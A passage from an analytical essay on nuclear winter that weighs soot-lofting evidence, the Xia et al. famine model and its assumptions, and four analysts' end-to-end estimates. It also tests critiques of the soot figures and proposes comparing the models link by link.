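Both figures are higher than the 6% from Los Alamos and much lower than the four-fifths assumed by Rutgers and Colorado. They assume that all the soot that escapes rain enters the upper troposphere, where sunlight can lift it into the stratosphere. But these shares measure slightly different things, because the Los Alamos figure counts only soot above 12 kilometres after 40 minutes, before sunlight has had time to lift it, while the Australian figure includes smoke that rose later.

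It is also unclear whether a city fire would send a larger or smaller share of its smoke into the stratosphere than the Australian forest fires did, though three points suggest a larger share. Temperate forests hold about 11.5 kg of fuel per square metre on average, so the Australian fires show that smoke can reach the stratosphere from fuel loads far below the firestorm threshold. A nuclear explosion would light a whole area at once, and the plume from such a fire mixes less with cool air than the plume from a long, thin fire front. City smoke would also contain more soot and absorb more sunlight.

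The well-known plumes came from exceptional fires, as the Los Alamos team objected when Robock and his colleagues cited wildfires as evidence that moisture matters. Many of the Australian fires never produced a pyrocumulonimbus cloud, and much of the smoke that reached the stratosphere came from about a week of extreme burning. If the committee had been able to isolate that week, the share of smoke reaching the stratosphere would probably have been higher, which shows how much that share varies between fires. Collapsed buildings would also slow a city fire, an effect with no parallel in a forest.

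The wartime record adds little evidence about lofting. The Hamburg plume rose an estimated 9 to 12 kilometres, roughly to the tropopause at that latitude, and estimates for Hiroshima are uncertain. Hamburg shows that a firestorm with plenty of fuel can send smoke high enough for sunlight to heat it and lift it further, but it doesn't show how much of the soot reached that height.

### How fuel affects height

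A heavier fuel load can produce both more soot and more heat to lift it. Treating high soot and high lofting as independent pessimistic assumptions therefore makes the combination seem less likely than it is.

Suppose half the fires in a war burn 10 kg of fuel per square metre and send 5% of their soot into the stratosphere, while the other half burn 100 kg and send up 50%. The percentages are invented for illustration. At 20 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel, the light fires put 10 grams into the stratosphere from each square metre and the heavy fires put up 1,000 grams, for an average of 505. An analyst who multiplied the average soot by the average share would get about 300 grams, which is 40% too low.

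The same link also strengthens the case for a low estimate when fuel is scarce. If a city holds a tenth of the fuel that Toon's group assumed, the soot reaching the stratosphere could fall by much more than a factor of ten. In his table, Bean corrects separately for the choice of flammable targets and for the share of soot that gets high enough. A large correction for height is easier to defend if he is right about the targets, but it should shrink along with the target correction if he is wrong.

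More fuel does not always raise the share of smoke that reaches high altitude. The share hardly changed in the Los Alamos simulations, where no moisture helped the plumes rise. In the Colorado simulations at 75% humidity, quadrupling the burning area cut the share above 12 kilometres from 13.6% to 5.6%, although the total amount of smoke above that height still rose. Concrete also weakens the link between fuel and lofting, because the densest districts may hold the most fuel and also leave the most rubble. How strong the link is in a real city remains unknown.

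A hundred fires in one region would burn in the same season and could share much of the same weather. A dry spell or strong winds could keep much of their smoke low, while humid, still air could help smoke from most of them rise higher. Errors in the assumed weather would therefore not average out over a hundred cities, whereas errors in the fuel load of individual districts might. The National Academies recommend that researchers test a range of smoke heights, quantities and compositions instead of relying on a single assumed height.

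Such tests need to keep their fuel and plume assumptions consistent with each other. An analyst who accepts the 240 kg per square metre behind the 5 Tg estimate can't simply use the 6% share from a dry suburban fire. It would also be inconsistent to take the light fuel load from Los Alamos and assume that four-fifths of its soot will rise to the edge of the stratosphere.

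## From soot to famine: cooling, crops and food supply

The estimate of more than 5 billion deaths assumes the soot is already in the upper atmosphere. Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, published it with Robock and other colleagues in the journal *Nature Food* in August 2022. They simulated the climate for six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 Tg, used crop and fishery models to estimate how much food each country would have left, and calculated how many people that food could support.

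### Six amounts of soot

Xia's team took its soot amounts from three earlier papers by the Rutgers and Colorado group rather than calculating them, so every dispute about targets, fuel and smoke height carries over to the famine estimate. *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* (Robock, Xia and colleagues, 2023) reprinted the results along with the wars assumed to produce each amount of soot.

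| Soot | Warheads on urban targets | Yield of each | Killed directly | Without food at the end of year 2 | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 | 15 kt | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 Tg | 250 | 15 kt | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 Tg | 250 | 50 kt | 97 million | 1,426 million | 21% |
| 37 Tg | 250 | 100 kt | 127 million | 2,081 million | 31% |
| 47 Tg | 500 | 100 kt | 164 million | 2,512 million | 37% |
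| 150 Tg | 4,400 | 100 kt | 360 million | 5,341 million | 80% |

The shares are based on a population of 6.7 billion, because the food and population data come from 2010. The first five wars are between India and Pakistan. In the last war, warheads hit the United States, Russia, China, Japan, France, Germany and the United Kingdom.

The 150 Tg case puts 4,400 warheads on urban targets. In the National Academies' largest war, 400 of the 2,000 warheads hit urban targets. Robock and colleagues count roughly 4,000 warheads deployed by all the nuclear powers in 2023, fewer than the 150 Tg case uses on urban targets alone. The group calls its wars illustrative and notes that many other wars could produce the same amounts of soot. That is a fair defence if readers take the result as conditional: if 150 Tg reaches the upper atmosphere, about this many people run out of food. The defence doesn't help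 show that a war between the United States and Russia would produce 150 Tg.

Press coverage did not always mention the worst-case condition. Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* described the 5 billion deaths as a worst case, but CU Boulder wrote in its headline that nuclear war "would" kill billions.

Later researchers have often started from the same 150 Tg of soot. Rivers, Hinge and colleagues used it in *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* to test ways of feeding people, and *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* used it to design diets. Because both studies assume the soot estimate, their results can't confirm it. By contrast, *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, a study of how New Zealand could feed itself, includes a case with no nuclear winter because the size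 of the effect is so uncertain.

### Colder fields and smaller harvests

*Even a limited nuclear war would starve millions of people*, written for The Conversation by some members of the research team, summarizes the study's main results. With 5 Tg of soot, sunlight over the world's crop regions would at first fall by about 10%, and the global average temperature would drop by up to 1–2°C. Food production would be 7% lower over the first five years, almost double the largest fall since records began in 1961.

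With 150 Tg of soot, temperatures would be 10–15°C lower for five years. Sunlight would fall by 50–80%, rainfall over crop regions by more than half, and food from land and sea by more than 80%. Recovery would take more than a decade. Conditions on farmland would be worse than the global average. Rivers and colleagues report that by the end of the second year croplands would be 16°C colder on average, with 85% less sunlight. They also report that Xia's team put crop losses at 89%.

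The climate calculation is one of the better-supported links, once an amount of soot is assumed. The Rutgers and Colorado group simulated 150 Tg of soot in 2007 and again in 2019 with a more detailed model. The newer model removed the smoke faster but produced more cooling in the first few years, and Robock and colleagues describe the results as remarkably similar. The same group ran both models, but Los Alamos also found similar cooling when it started with the group's 5 Tg of soot at the same height. The National Academies committee also considers knowledge of the climate system relatively robust.

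The harvest estimates have been tested less. Xia's team modelled maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat in each country, along with grass for grazing animals and the world's catch of sea fish. An earlier study by an overlapping team used several crop models for the 5 Tg case and found that production of the four main crops would fall by 12% (±4 points) in the worst year. That is higher than the five-year average of 7%, as one would expect.

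Shi, Montes and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes*, used a model that allows for faster-maturing maize where temperatures are lower. In that model, annual maize production could fall by 7% after a 5 Tg war and by 80% after a 150 Tg war, and would take 7 to 12 years to recover. These losses are close to those in the 2022 study, but Xia co-authored both papers, so the newer one is not a fully independent check. The results suggest that switching to faster-maturing varieties would save little of the maize crop in the worst case. Nobody has calibrated crop models for light this dim, and researchers were still running growth-chamber trials in early 2026.

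Fishing could not make up the difference. Less light and colder water would reduce the algae that marine life depends on, and many fish stocks are already depleted. Heavier fishing after a war might bring a small extra catch at first, followed by a steep decline.

### From missing calories to missing people

To turn food into survivors, Xia's team made four main assumptions:

- People eat all stored food within months of the war, so only new production counts by the second year.
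- International trade in food stops, and each country lives on what it produces.
- Half of the crops normally fed to livestock go to people instead, and the other half still feed animals.
- Survivors each get an average of 1,911 kcal a day, enough for regular physical activity, and everyone else gets nothing.

Suppose a country of 100 million people can supply 1,500 kcal per person per day, which is 78% of the minimum. Under the rule, 78 million people are assumed to get the minimum and the other 22 million to get no food.

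Real governments and families would divide food differently, and how that changes the death toll depends on how bad the shortage is. If the same country shared its food equally, everyone would be underfed at 1,500 kcal a day, but many of the 22 million would probably survive. According to The Conversation, more than 700 million people were undernourished in 2020, nearly three times the number without food in the 5 Tg case. The rule therefore probably exaggerates deaths in mild shortages.

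In a severe shortage the rule has the opposite effect. If the country could supply only 382 kcal per person, a fifth of the minimum, equal shares would leave nobody with enough to live on, while the rule would keep 20 million people fully fed. The team's calculation for the 150 Tg case therefore assumes that food is allocated extremely efficiently. It also assumes that the people who get none accept this peacefully. Robock and colleagues acknowledge that people without food would probably attack those who had it, causing more deaths.

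The team found that if people also ate all the food that households normally waste, the number without food at 150 Tg would fall from 5,341 million to 5,081 million. That is 260 million fewer people, but a reduction of only 5%.

### How much depends on trade

The end of trade is probably the most important assumption in the 5 Tg case. In Rivers and colleagues' model, world food supplies normally come to about 116% of what people need. A 7% cut would leave about 108%, enough for everyone if food moved freely to where people needed it.

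In the same model, if trade stops but the climate stays normal, only 94% of the world's food needs would be met, even with strict rationing and with crops diverted from animals and biofuels to people, because some countries can't feed themselves. This 6% shortfall is larger than the 4% of people without food in Xia's 5 Tg case. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since Rivers and colleagues used 2020 data and a higher minimum of 2,100 kcal. But they suggest that much of the 5 Tg toll could come from the end of trade rather than from the cooling.

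The earlier 5 Tg study, which included a model of the food trade, found that trade and national reserves could largely absorb the first year's losses but would not prevent later shortages. By the fifth year, the supply of maize and wheat would be 13% lower worldwide and more than 20% lower in 71 countries with a combined population of 1.3 billion. These losses would fall most heavily on poor countries that already struggle to import enough food.

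Trade might stop, since governments have banned food exports in much smaller emergencies. Rivers and colleagues cite the rice crisis of 2007–08, the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, and the period after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. They think bans by a few large exporters could spread to most countries. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues used a network model of food trade in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (2025) and found that a sudden loss of sunlight could cut many countries' imports by 50–100%. Sea ice could also block some ports, including some in the Yellow Sea.

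Some trade might survive, because Australia and Argentina would probably still have food to spare and might export some of it in return for other goods or later favours. Assuming that trade stops completely for years is therefore pessimistic for a regional war, though more plausible for a global one. The collapse of trade also depends on the size of the harvest loss, because governments have more reason to ban exports when crops fail everywhere.

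### Whether farmers and governments would adapt

The 2022 blog post *That one apocalyptic nuclear famine paper is bunk* criticized the study for assuming that farmers would keep planting the same crops on the same land after temperatures fell by 10°C. The blogger expected people to switch to hardier crops and clear new farmland in the tropics, including in the Amazon. The team did allow for some changes to livestock feed and household waste, so the charge that people in the model "do literally nothing" is too strong. But the main objection, about what farmers plant and where, is fair. One commenter replied that studies of ordinary climate change often make the same simplification. Others doubted that farmers could get the seeds, spare parts and advice they would need.

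Robock and colleagues gave similar reasons the following year, without naming any critic. They argued that changing crops quickly would be very difficult because food reserves would last only a few months and farmers would lack seeds, fertiliser, labour and knowledge.

Rivers and colleagues quantified the disagreement. Most of them work for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, an organisation that promotes emergency food sources. They used the harvest losses from Xia's team for 150 Tg of soot to calculate what share of the world's population could get 2,100 kcal a day in the hardest month. With no trade and no adaptation, the share was 15%, close to the 19% they attribute to Xia's team under similar assumptions. This agreement is a check on the food accounting but not on the harvest losses, which are the same in both studies.

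They then added adaptations in stages.

| Adaptations at 150 Tg | Needs met without trade | Needs met with trade |
|---|---|---|
| Less waste, and less food used for animals and biofuels | 29% | 52% |
| Also rationing stores and feeding people before animals | 51% | 69% |
| Also all five "resilient foods" | 68% | 109% |

The resilient foods are cold-tolerant crops moved to the tropics, seaweed, greenhouse crops, sugar made from wood and other plant fibre, and protein from microbes fed on natural gas. Without trade, each alone would feed another 2–6% of the population.

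The estimate for cold-tolerant crops is directly relevant to the blog post. Rivers and colleagues assume that moving these crops to the tropics would raise world harvests in the coldest year from 11% of normal to 17%. That increase of about half would be valuable, but it would still leave most people without food at 150 Tg. The calculation does not include new farmland, so it does not test part of the critic's argument.

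The food supply also depends on how quickly countries use their stores. Xia's team assumed that stores would be gone within months. Rivers and colleagues found that saving them for the coldest years would raise the share of needs met without trade from 29% to 37%. That calculation includes the reserves that countries normally carry over in case of a poor harvest, and if those stayed untouched, the share would be 28%. The size of the stores also depends on the month in which the war starts. The 150 Tg war begins in May, before the main northern harvests, and a commenter on the blog post suspected that the team had chosen that date to make stocks look small.

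The table also shows that two pessimistic assumptions can reinforce each other. Starting from 51%, trade alone adds 18 points and resilient foods alone add 17, but the two together add 58. Without trade, a country with a long coast can grow more seaweed than its people can eat while an inland country starves. The Conversation reports that cutting waste and diverting animal feed after a small war would help only in large food-exporting countries. Assuming that trade has stopped therefore makes every other adaptation look less useful than it would be with trade.

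The 109% figure relies on stacked optimistic assumptions, since it requires trade to continue and every adaptation to work. Factories would have to make about 70,000 tonnes of rope a day for the seaweed farms, roughly 300 times their output in 2016. Builders would have to put up 190 million hectares of greenhouses, an area about the size of Mexico. Rivers and colleagues also assume that governments or others would spend between $30 million and $300 million on preparation before the war, and they describe their analysis as a best-case response. Neither 15% nor 109% is a forecast. Both figures assume the same soot, cooling and initial harvest losses, and they differ only in how people respond.

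### Harms that the estimate omits

Xia's team also left out several harms that would raise the toll. Farms need fertiliser, seeds, fuel and machinery parts, and Robock and colleagues expect all these supplies to stop. They lacked the expertise to model this or a general collapse of society. Rivers and colleagues also left out these losses, but note that a lack of such supplies can reduce harvests enormously.

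This omission fits poorly with the assumption about trade. A crisis that stopped every shipment of grain would probably also interrupt shipments of fertiliser and fuel. The model combines a pessimistic assumption about food imports with an optimistic one about imported farm supplies. Correcting only the first would bias the estimate low.

Soot that heats the stratosphere also destroys ozone, which lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground once the smoke thins. Shi and colleagues found that UV damage to maize would peak six to eight years after the war and could reduce harvests further. This damage would therefore have little effect on a count of people without food at the end of the second year, but it could delay recovery and add deaths later. The 2022 count also leaves out other later deaths, since harvests would stay low for years. The smaller surviving population would need less food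 by then, but would also have fewer people to farm.

The calculation also omits radioactive contamination of food, which Robock and colleagues expect to matter mostly near the targets. Wrecked ports, power cuts, mass migration and the loss of imported medicines could affect many more people. The National Academies committee points out that hoarding and unrest would worsen a shortage, while cooperation would ease it. It concluded that researchers lack the data and models to link a given war to precise social outcomes, so the four-figure precision of "5,341 million" is an artefact of the calculation.

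In the largest case, the omitted harms could raise the toll by at most about a quarter, because 5.34 billion of 6.7 billion people already have no food. In the 5 Tg case, the toll would rise 26-fold if everyone died. But that war involves only India and Pakistan, so most of the world's farms would be far from any bombing, and the omitted harms would have to reach them through trade and finance.

### When extra soot adds less harm

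Cooling grows more slowly than the amount of soot. The 150 Tg case has 30 times as much soot as the 5 Tg case but only about 5 to 15 times as much cooling. One reason is that soot can absorb only the light that reaches it. If every 5 Tg blocked a tenth of the remaining sunlight, 50 Tg would block 65%, 100 Tg would block 88% and 150 Tg would block 96%. The last 50 Tg would block only another 8% of the original sunlight. This calculation ignores how particles clump together and fall out, but it shows why the effect levels off. Crop losses and deaths also level off, since they can't exceed the whole harvest or the whole population.

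In the published results, however, deaths level off later than one might expect. They rise almost in proportion to the soot up to 47 Tg, with each of the first five cases leaving between 51 and 58 million people without food per teragram. Between 47 and 150 Tg, each extra teragram adds only about 27 million, which brings the overall figure down to 36 million per teragram at 150 Tg.

Halving the soot estimate therefore has a smaller proportional effect at the high end of the scale. If the true figure were half of 47 Tg, the number of people without food would also fall by about half. If it were 75 Tg instead of 150, a straight line between the two largest cases gives about 3.3 billion people without food, a reduction of 39%, or 2 billion people.

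The death toll is much more sensitive to larger errors in the soot estimate. If the estimate of 150 Tg were ten times too high, the true figure would be 15 Tg and the toll would fall to about 870 million, roughly a sixth of the original. The smallest of Bean's overall corrections, a factor of 48, would reduce 150 Tg to about 3 Tg, below the lowest amount that Xia's team studied.

At such low amounts, overestimating the soot could inflate the estimated death toll more than proportionally. The world normally has surplus food and some reserves, so a small enough loss might cause little or no famine as long as trade continued. Governments would also have less reason to stop exports after a barely noticeable cooling. An analyst who applied the rate of 51 million deaths per teragram to the 0.2 Tg that Los Alamos found above 12 kilometres would get about 10 million deaths, but would be assuming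 that trade collapses even when the harvest has barely changed.

The levelling off also means that an analyst needs to run the famine model for each possible amount of soot and then average the deaths. If harm were proportional to soot, the expected harm would depend only on the mean amount of soot, but this no longer holds above about 47 Tg. Suppose 5 Tg and 150 Tg are equally likely. The mean is 77.5 Tg, which on the same straight line gives about 3.35 billion people without food, while the average of the two outcomes is about 2.8 billion. Putting the mean soot into the model would therefore overstate the expected toll by about a fifth.

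## Running the whole nuclear chain with different inputs

Xia's team started with soot already in the upper atmosphere, and the fire studies stop well short of modelling famine. Luisa Rodriguez, Michael Hinge, Vasco Grilo and Stan Pinsent have each tried to connect the two by running the chain from warheads to cooling or deaths. They took most of their physics from the rival research groups.

| | Rodriguez | Hinge | Grilo | Pinsent |
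|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | Any US–Russia exchange, even one detonation | Full-scale war between Russia and NATO | At least 1,070 detonations, any countries | At least 100 detonations, involving the US or Russia |
| Warheads | About 2,400 at military targets, plus possible attacks on cities | Up to 4,000 ready to fire | 2,090 on average | A range built from forecasts |
| Cities | Probably 1–20 strikes if attacked at all, possibly hundreds | About 200–750 firestorms | 21.5% of detonations, or about 450 | About 30% of detonations (0.7–80%) |
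| Source of soot figures | Toon's group | Toon's group, with less fuel burned and fewer firestorms | Midpoint of the two camps on a logarithmic scale | A distribution stretching from one camp to the other |
| Soot | 30 Tg (14–66) | 20–50 Tg | 22 Tg | No single figure |
| Cooling | 1.6–4.2°C | 2–6°C | Not estimated | Under 1°C over land in more than 75% of cases |
| Famine deaths | 5.5 billion (2.7–7.5 billion) | Probably more than the direct deaths | 392 million (2 million to 1.45 billion) | 75,000 a year on average, allowing for the chance of war |

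### Similar soot, different death tolls

Rodriguez and Grilo estimate similar amounts of soot, 30 Tg and 22 Tg, but her death toll is 14 times his. Differences in fire and smoke explain little of that gap. On the figures from Xia's team, 30 Tg would leave about 1.6 billion people without food, and Rodriguez's toll is 3.4 times that. 22 Tg would leave about 1.2 billion without food, and Grilo's toll is about a third of that.

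In 2019, before Xia's study, Rodriguez drew an S-shaped curve by judgement through a handful of earlier estimates. She called this part of her model extremely speculative. One of the estimates put the possible toll of a regional war at up to 2 billion, by counting everyone who was already short of food and more than a billion people in China who might become so.

Grilo started from Xia's results but assumed that trade would continue, people would eat all the grain now fed to livestock, and households would waste no food. He didn't expect all of this to happen, but used the assumptions to stand in for foreign aid, hardier crops and other responses that Xia's team had left out. Under these assumptions, nobody starves below about 11 Tg of soot. He counted only deaths caused by the change in climate, not those caused by wrecked ports and power stations.

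The two estimates also cover different wars. Rodriguez's applies to any exchange with at least one detonation in the United States or Russia, although her inputs assume thousands of detonations. Grilo gives a first detonation only a 10.3% chance of leading to a large war, and assumes that smaller wars cause no famine by changing the climate. Given a first detonation, his expected toll is about 40 million, which widens the gap between the two estimates from 14-fold to more than 130-fold.

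Hinge's and Pinsent's temperatures are no easier to compare. Hinge gives the average cooling for the whole planet after an all-out war. Pinsent gives the cooling over land, which would be greater than over the sea, and includes wars with only a hundred detonations, most of them at military targets. Their views on the physics would look further apart if both measured cooling over the same area, but closer if both considered only the largest wars.

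### Averaging too early

Rodriguez's range for smoke is narrower than her inputs imply. In her model, a war without attacks on cities produces 7 to 12 Tg of smoke, and one in which both sides attack cities produces about 78 Tg. She multiplied the smoke from attacks on cities by the probability of such attacks, which averages these wars together. The resulting 90% range, 14 to 66 Tg, excludes the smoke totals for both kinds of war.

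She estimated at most an 81% chance that Russia would attack cities and at most a 59% chance that the United States would. Even at those values, there would be about an 8% chance that neither country attacked cities, if they decided independently. The lower end of a 90% range should therefore be 12 Tg or less.

Rodriguez checked her model for bias by listing 34 simplifying assumptions, scoring each for the direction and size of its likely error, and adding the scores. The total was 12 points towards overestimation, out of a possible 102, which she took as some risk of an overestimate. But errors in a chain multiply. If each point meant a 10% overestimate, 12 points would make the result about three times too high.

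Grilo's averaging has the opposite effect. He used expected values at nearly every link, but not at the most disputed one, the soot that reaches the stratosphere per kiloton exploded over a city. There he derived one value from the Los Alamos papers and another, 68 times as high, from papers by Toon's group, and took their geometric mean. If the two values are the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution, their geometric mean is the distribution's median. The distribution's mean is 2.3 times as high, and using it would raise his soot estimate from 22 to 50 Tg.

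Grilo decided against using the mean because an unrealistic upper tail can dominate the mean of a fitted curve. That concern is reasonable, but the choice matters even without a tail. He calculates that the Los Alamos value alone would give about 47 million deaths and the Toon value about 3.2 billion. Someone who thought the two values equally likely to be right should expect the average of those outcomes, about 1.6 billion deaths, which is four times his figure.

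The inputs to a chain have to describe the same war, and a mismatch between two of Grilo's also pushes his estimate up. He assumed that cities hold about 220 kg of fuel per square metre, an average that gives Indian cities more than half the weight. But India and Pakistan have only about 330 warheads between them, so most of the bombs in a war with more than 1,000 detonations would have to fall elsewhere. Using his values for American and Russian cities, 90 and 130 kg, would cut the soot to about 14 Tg. On his curve, that would cut the deaths more than tenfold, to roughly 30 million, because 14 Tg is only just above the level at which he assumes starvation begins.

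Grilo also criticised Hinge for drawing a line midway between the two camps on a linear scale, where the higher estimate dominates. But Hinge's calculation averages over fires, not over competing theories. If half the fires in a war become firestorms and half do not, their soot adds up, so the arithmetic mean is correct and a geometric mean would understate the total.

### The input behind most of the spread

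Pinsent tested his model by changing one input at a time. When he considered only wars with at least 1,000 detonations, the expected cooling was still modest. He then changed the range for stratospheric soot from a hundred small detonations. Raising the lower limit from 0.0044 Tg to 0.5 Tg, while leaving the upper limit at 5 Tg, changed the results radically. He concluded that the most important uncertainty is how much soot burning cities can send into the stratosphere.

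This change raises the median amount of soot about 11-fold, from 0.15 to 1.6 Tg, but the mean less than threefold, from 0.7 to 1.9 Tg. Pinsent's main finding, that most large wars would cause little cooling, therefore depends heavily on how low the bottom of the range is. Expected harm depends much more on the top of the range, which he did not change.

The low end is also uncertain. Pinsent and Grilo both started from the Los Alamos papers, but Pinsent got 0.0044 Tg for the hundred-bomb war and Grilo got 0.047 Tg, almost 11 times as much. Both corrected for the laboratory's assumption that all burned fuel turns into soot. Grilo also allowed for heavier fuel loads and for soot that rises after the first 40 minutes. Pinsent justified his correction differently, saying the original 0.2 Tg had not allowed for soot that fails to reach the stratosphere, but that figure already counted only the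 soot above 12 kilometres.

Targeting has a wide range in Pinsent's model too, with between 0.7% and 80% of detonations over cities. But he assumes that a detonation at a military target puts a tenth as much soot into the stratosphere as one over a city, so going from the bottom of the range to the top raises the total soot only about eightfold. Doing the same for soot per detonation raises the total more than a thousandfold.

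Lofting also matters most in Hinge's figures. For 250 detonations of 100 kilotons each, he starts with the 37 Tg that Toon's group would expect. This falls to 19.5 Tg if less fuel burns, as Los Alamos assumes, and to 2.9 Tg if he keeps the original fuel but assumes no firestorms. In 2024 he added that he had become more worried about nuclear winter, because the Los Alamos simulations left out the moisture that helps smoke rise.

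The human response adds about as much uncertainty to the death toll as the soot does. Grilo gave ranges for four inputs, and the ratio of the 95th percentile to the 5th was 3.7 for the number of detonations, 4.4 for their yield, 68 for soot per kiloton, and 100 for the share of people who starve at a given level of soot. He called the last a guess "out of thin air". Treating the four as independent and lognormal, he got a combined ratio of 702. Multiplying the four ratios would have given about 111,000, which is inflated because it puts all four inputs at their extremes together. Soot per kiloton accounts for about 42% of the variance and the human response for 49%. Both percentages are somewhat too high because he gave no range for the share of detonations over cities.

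Pinsent admits that he may have compounded small errors downwards, and several of his choices support this. His lower limit leaves out moisture and the later lifting of smoke by sunlight. He capped the soot from a hundred small bombs at 5 Tg because the uncapped distribution gave a 1% chance of more than 21 Tg, which he considered infeasible. Some cap is reasonable, but this one halves the mean and rules out the possibility that Toon's group has underestimated the soot. Hinge objects that Pinsent's range for the number of detonations is also too low for countries with thousands of weapons and strong reasons to use them before losing them.

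### Testing Bean's list of errors

Bean argues that Toon, Robock and Turco exaggerated at six points, which together make their soot estimate 48 to 468 times too high. In their scenario, 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each explode over the United States, Russia and other countries. Every factor in Bean's table is 1 or more, so his method can only lower the estimate.

Three of his six factors adjust the same quantity, the area that each weapon burns. He corrects for using Hiroshima as the model, for the flammability of cities in the 1940s, and for scaling the area in proportion to yield. Together these corrections reduce the area by a factor of 4 to 12. Scaled from Hiroshima in proportion to yield, a 100-kiloton weapon would burn about 87 square kilometres, which his corrections reduce to between 7 and 22. The lower figure is about half the area that burned at Hiroshima, where the bomb had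 less than a sixth of the yield.

Part of the excess arises because Bean calculated his scaling correction, a factor of 2 to 3, for a 400-kiloton warhead, while the weapons in the paper are 100 kilotons. His formulas give only 1.5 to 1.9 for that yield. Even that may be too much, since the area the heat reaches is roughly proportional to yield. Grilo checked this with Nukemap, an online calculator of weapon effects, and found that the area hot enough to ignite dry wood grew almost exactly in proportion to yield.

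The estimates from the 1980s provide a simpler test. For a 100-kiloton weapon, the National Research Council's rule gives 25 square kilometres, and the rival estimate by Crutzen and his colleagues gives 37.5. The paper's area is 2.3 to 3.5 times as large as these estimates.

Bean's combined factor of 3 for warheads and targets looks fair. Xia's team assumes 47 Tg of soot from 500 warheads of 100 kilotons over cities and 150 Tg from 4,400, so cutting the number of warheads to about a ninth cuts the soot to about a third. Soot decreases proportionally less than the number of warheads because the first warheads hit the places with the most to burn. The smaller war is in South Asia, where cities are denser, so the same reduction in a war between the United States and Russia might cut soot by more.

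Bean also cites an older study of an attack on American military sites with 3,030 warheads of 500 kilotons, which estimated 21 Tg of soot. Toon's group got 28 Tg from 1,000 warheads of 100 kilotons. Bean takes this as proof that the group's figure is inflated, but he also says the two attacks burned similar areas, so the soot per square kilometre was similar too. The comparison supports his objection that the group spreads its warheads out to burn as much as possible, but it doesn't suggest that the group exaggerates what a burning city emits.

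His largest factor, 4 to 13, is for the share of soot that reaches the stratosphere. He replaces the group's 80% with between 6% and 20%, and argues from the Australian bushfires that the true share may be only about 2%. He gets 2% by assuming that the fires made 1.3 to 4 Tg of soot from 400 Tg of wood, or 3 to 10 grams per kilogram. Forest fires emit about half a gram per kilogram, and with that value his calculation gives 5% to 11%.

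He also points to the burning oil wells in Kuwait, which released about 8 Tg of soot in total without a noticeable effect on the climate. But each well gave off at most about 2 gigawatts of heat, while a fire the size of Hiroshima's, burning at 40 kilowatts per square metre, would give off about 500 gigawatts. The Kuwaiti smoke therefore had far less heat to lift it.

The table uses a share between 15% and 45%. The low figure comes from the central estimates for the Australian fires, and the high figure is the share of smoke above 9 kilometres in the Colorado simulation at 75% humidity. The table also adds a link that Bean left out, the amount of soot produced per kilogram of fuel. The paper assumes 16 grams, about twice the 7.7 grams estimated for burning buildings.

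| Link | Bean's factor | Factor after testing |
|---|---|---|
| Number of warheads and choice of targets | 3 | about 3 |
| Area burned by each weapon | 4–12 | 2.3–3.5 |
| Soot per kg of fuel | not included | 1–2 |
| Share reaching the stratosphere | 4–13 | 2–5 |
| Product | 48–468 | 14–105 |

Multiplying all the low ends together and all the high ends together makes this range too wide as well. If the links are independent, a better range is about 20 to 70. Little evidence supports the corrections, and they also omit anything that might increase the amount of soot, such as fires started by broken gas pipes.

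The 150 Tg war scenario therefore does stack pessimistic assumptions. Its inputs lean high at four links in the chain, and correcting them lowers the soot to somewhere between 1 and 11 Tg. Based on figures from Xia's team, 11 Tg would still leave about 600 million people without food if trade stopped.

The charge of stacking pessimistic assumptions is weaker against the estimate that a hundred small bombs would produce 5 Tg of soot. India and Pakistan now have more than enough warheads for that war, and the bombs are the size of Hiroshima's, so no scaling for bomb size is needed. The objections to the burned area, the soot yield and the lofting still apply, and the estimate also assumes that the bombs fall on very crowded districts. For a war aimed at city centres, 5 Tg is a high-end but not absurd value.

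### Agreement that comes from shared inputs

Many papers report severe cooling or famine after a nuclear war, but they support the published soot figures less strongly than their number could suggest. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, a review of this research, points out that many studies rely on the same underlying modelling data. It calls for researchers to at least reproduce the climate simulations with other models.

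When the Livermore scientists modelled a hundred fires, they released 5 Tg of soot into their climate model to match the amount used in six earlier studies. All seven studies share this starting figure, so they don't provide seven separate estimates of how much soot the war would produce. The four analysts are not independent of these groups either. Rodriguez took her smoke figures from Toon's group, Pinsent converted soot into cooling with Xia's results, and Grilo used the same study to convert soot into deaths.

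Suppose every paper on a given war uses the same soot estimate, which could be wrong by a factor of 10, and each adds an independent error of up to a factor of 2. One paper's result is then uncertain by a factor of about 11. Averaging the results of ten papers reduces this only to about 10, because averaging shrinks only the independent errors.

Running different models with the same input helps test a later link in the chain. Los Alamos did this when it put the other group's figure of 5 Tg of soot into its own climate model. Researchers have also begun to run a Canadian climate model, developed independently of those used before, with small amounts of soot from nuclear war. If it produces similar cooling, the evidence for the climate link will be stronger, but the soot estimate will remain just as uncertain.

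### A proposal to compare models link by link

The National Academies committee wants to test each link in this way, following the example of climate scientists. In their comparison projects, many teams put the same inputs into different models and see where the results diverge. Climate scientists have organised more than 30 of these projects, on subjects from sea ice to El Niño. The committee found that there is too little modelling of nuclear war, that it is poorly organised, and that the existing models are not tested enough.

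It proposes that US agencies coordinate a set of comparisons. War-gaming specialists would produce a usable set of scenarios. Fire scientists would compare estimates of fuel, ignition and emissions, and others would compare models of the rising plume. Their results would set the inputs for a central comparison of climate models, which would then provide the inputs for work on crops, food supply and society. Each group would pass on a lower and an upper bound. Every team at a given link would start from the same prescribed values, so any disagreement among them would have to come from that link.

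To avoid stacking the bounds, the groups could also run several intermediate values and publish the result for each. An analyst could then give each value a probability and carry the whole distribution through the chain. Each fuel load would have to stay paired with a matching plume height.

The American Institute of Physics noted in its report on the proposal that the comparisons would need support from several disciplines. The committee did not say which comparison should come first. As of October 2026, none appears to have begun.

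The nearest step so far is *Accessible Climate and Impact Model Output* (Harrison, Faulkner and colleagues, 2026), which made existing simulation results on nuclear war easier for other researchers to use and check. The team includes Robock, Toon and Xia. But studies that build on these results will share the same soot assumptions.

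## How chains come out too low

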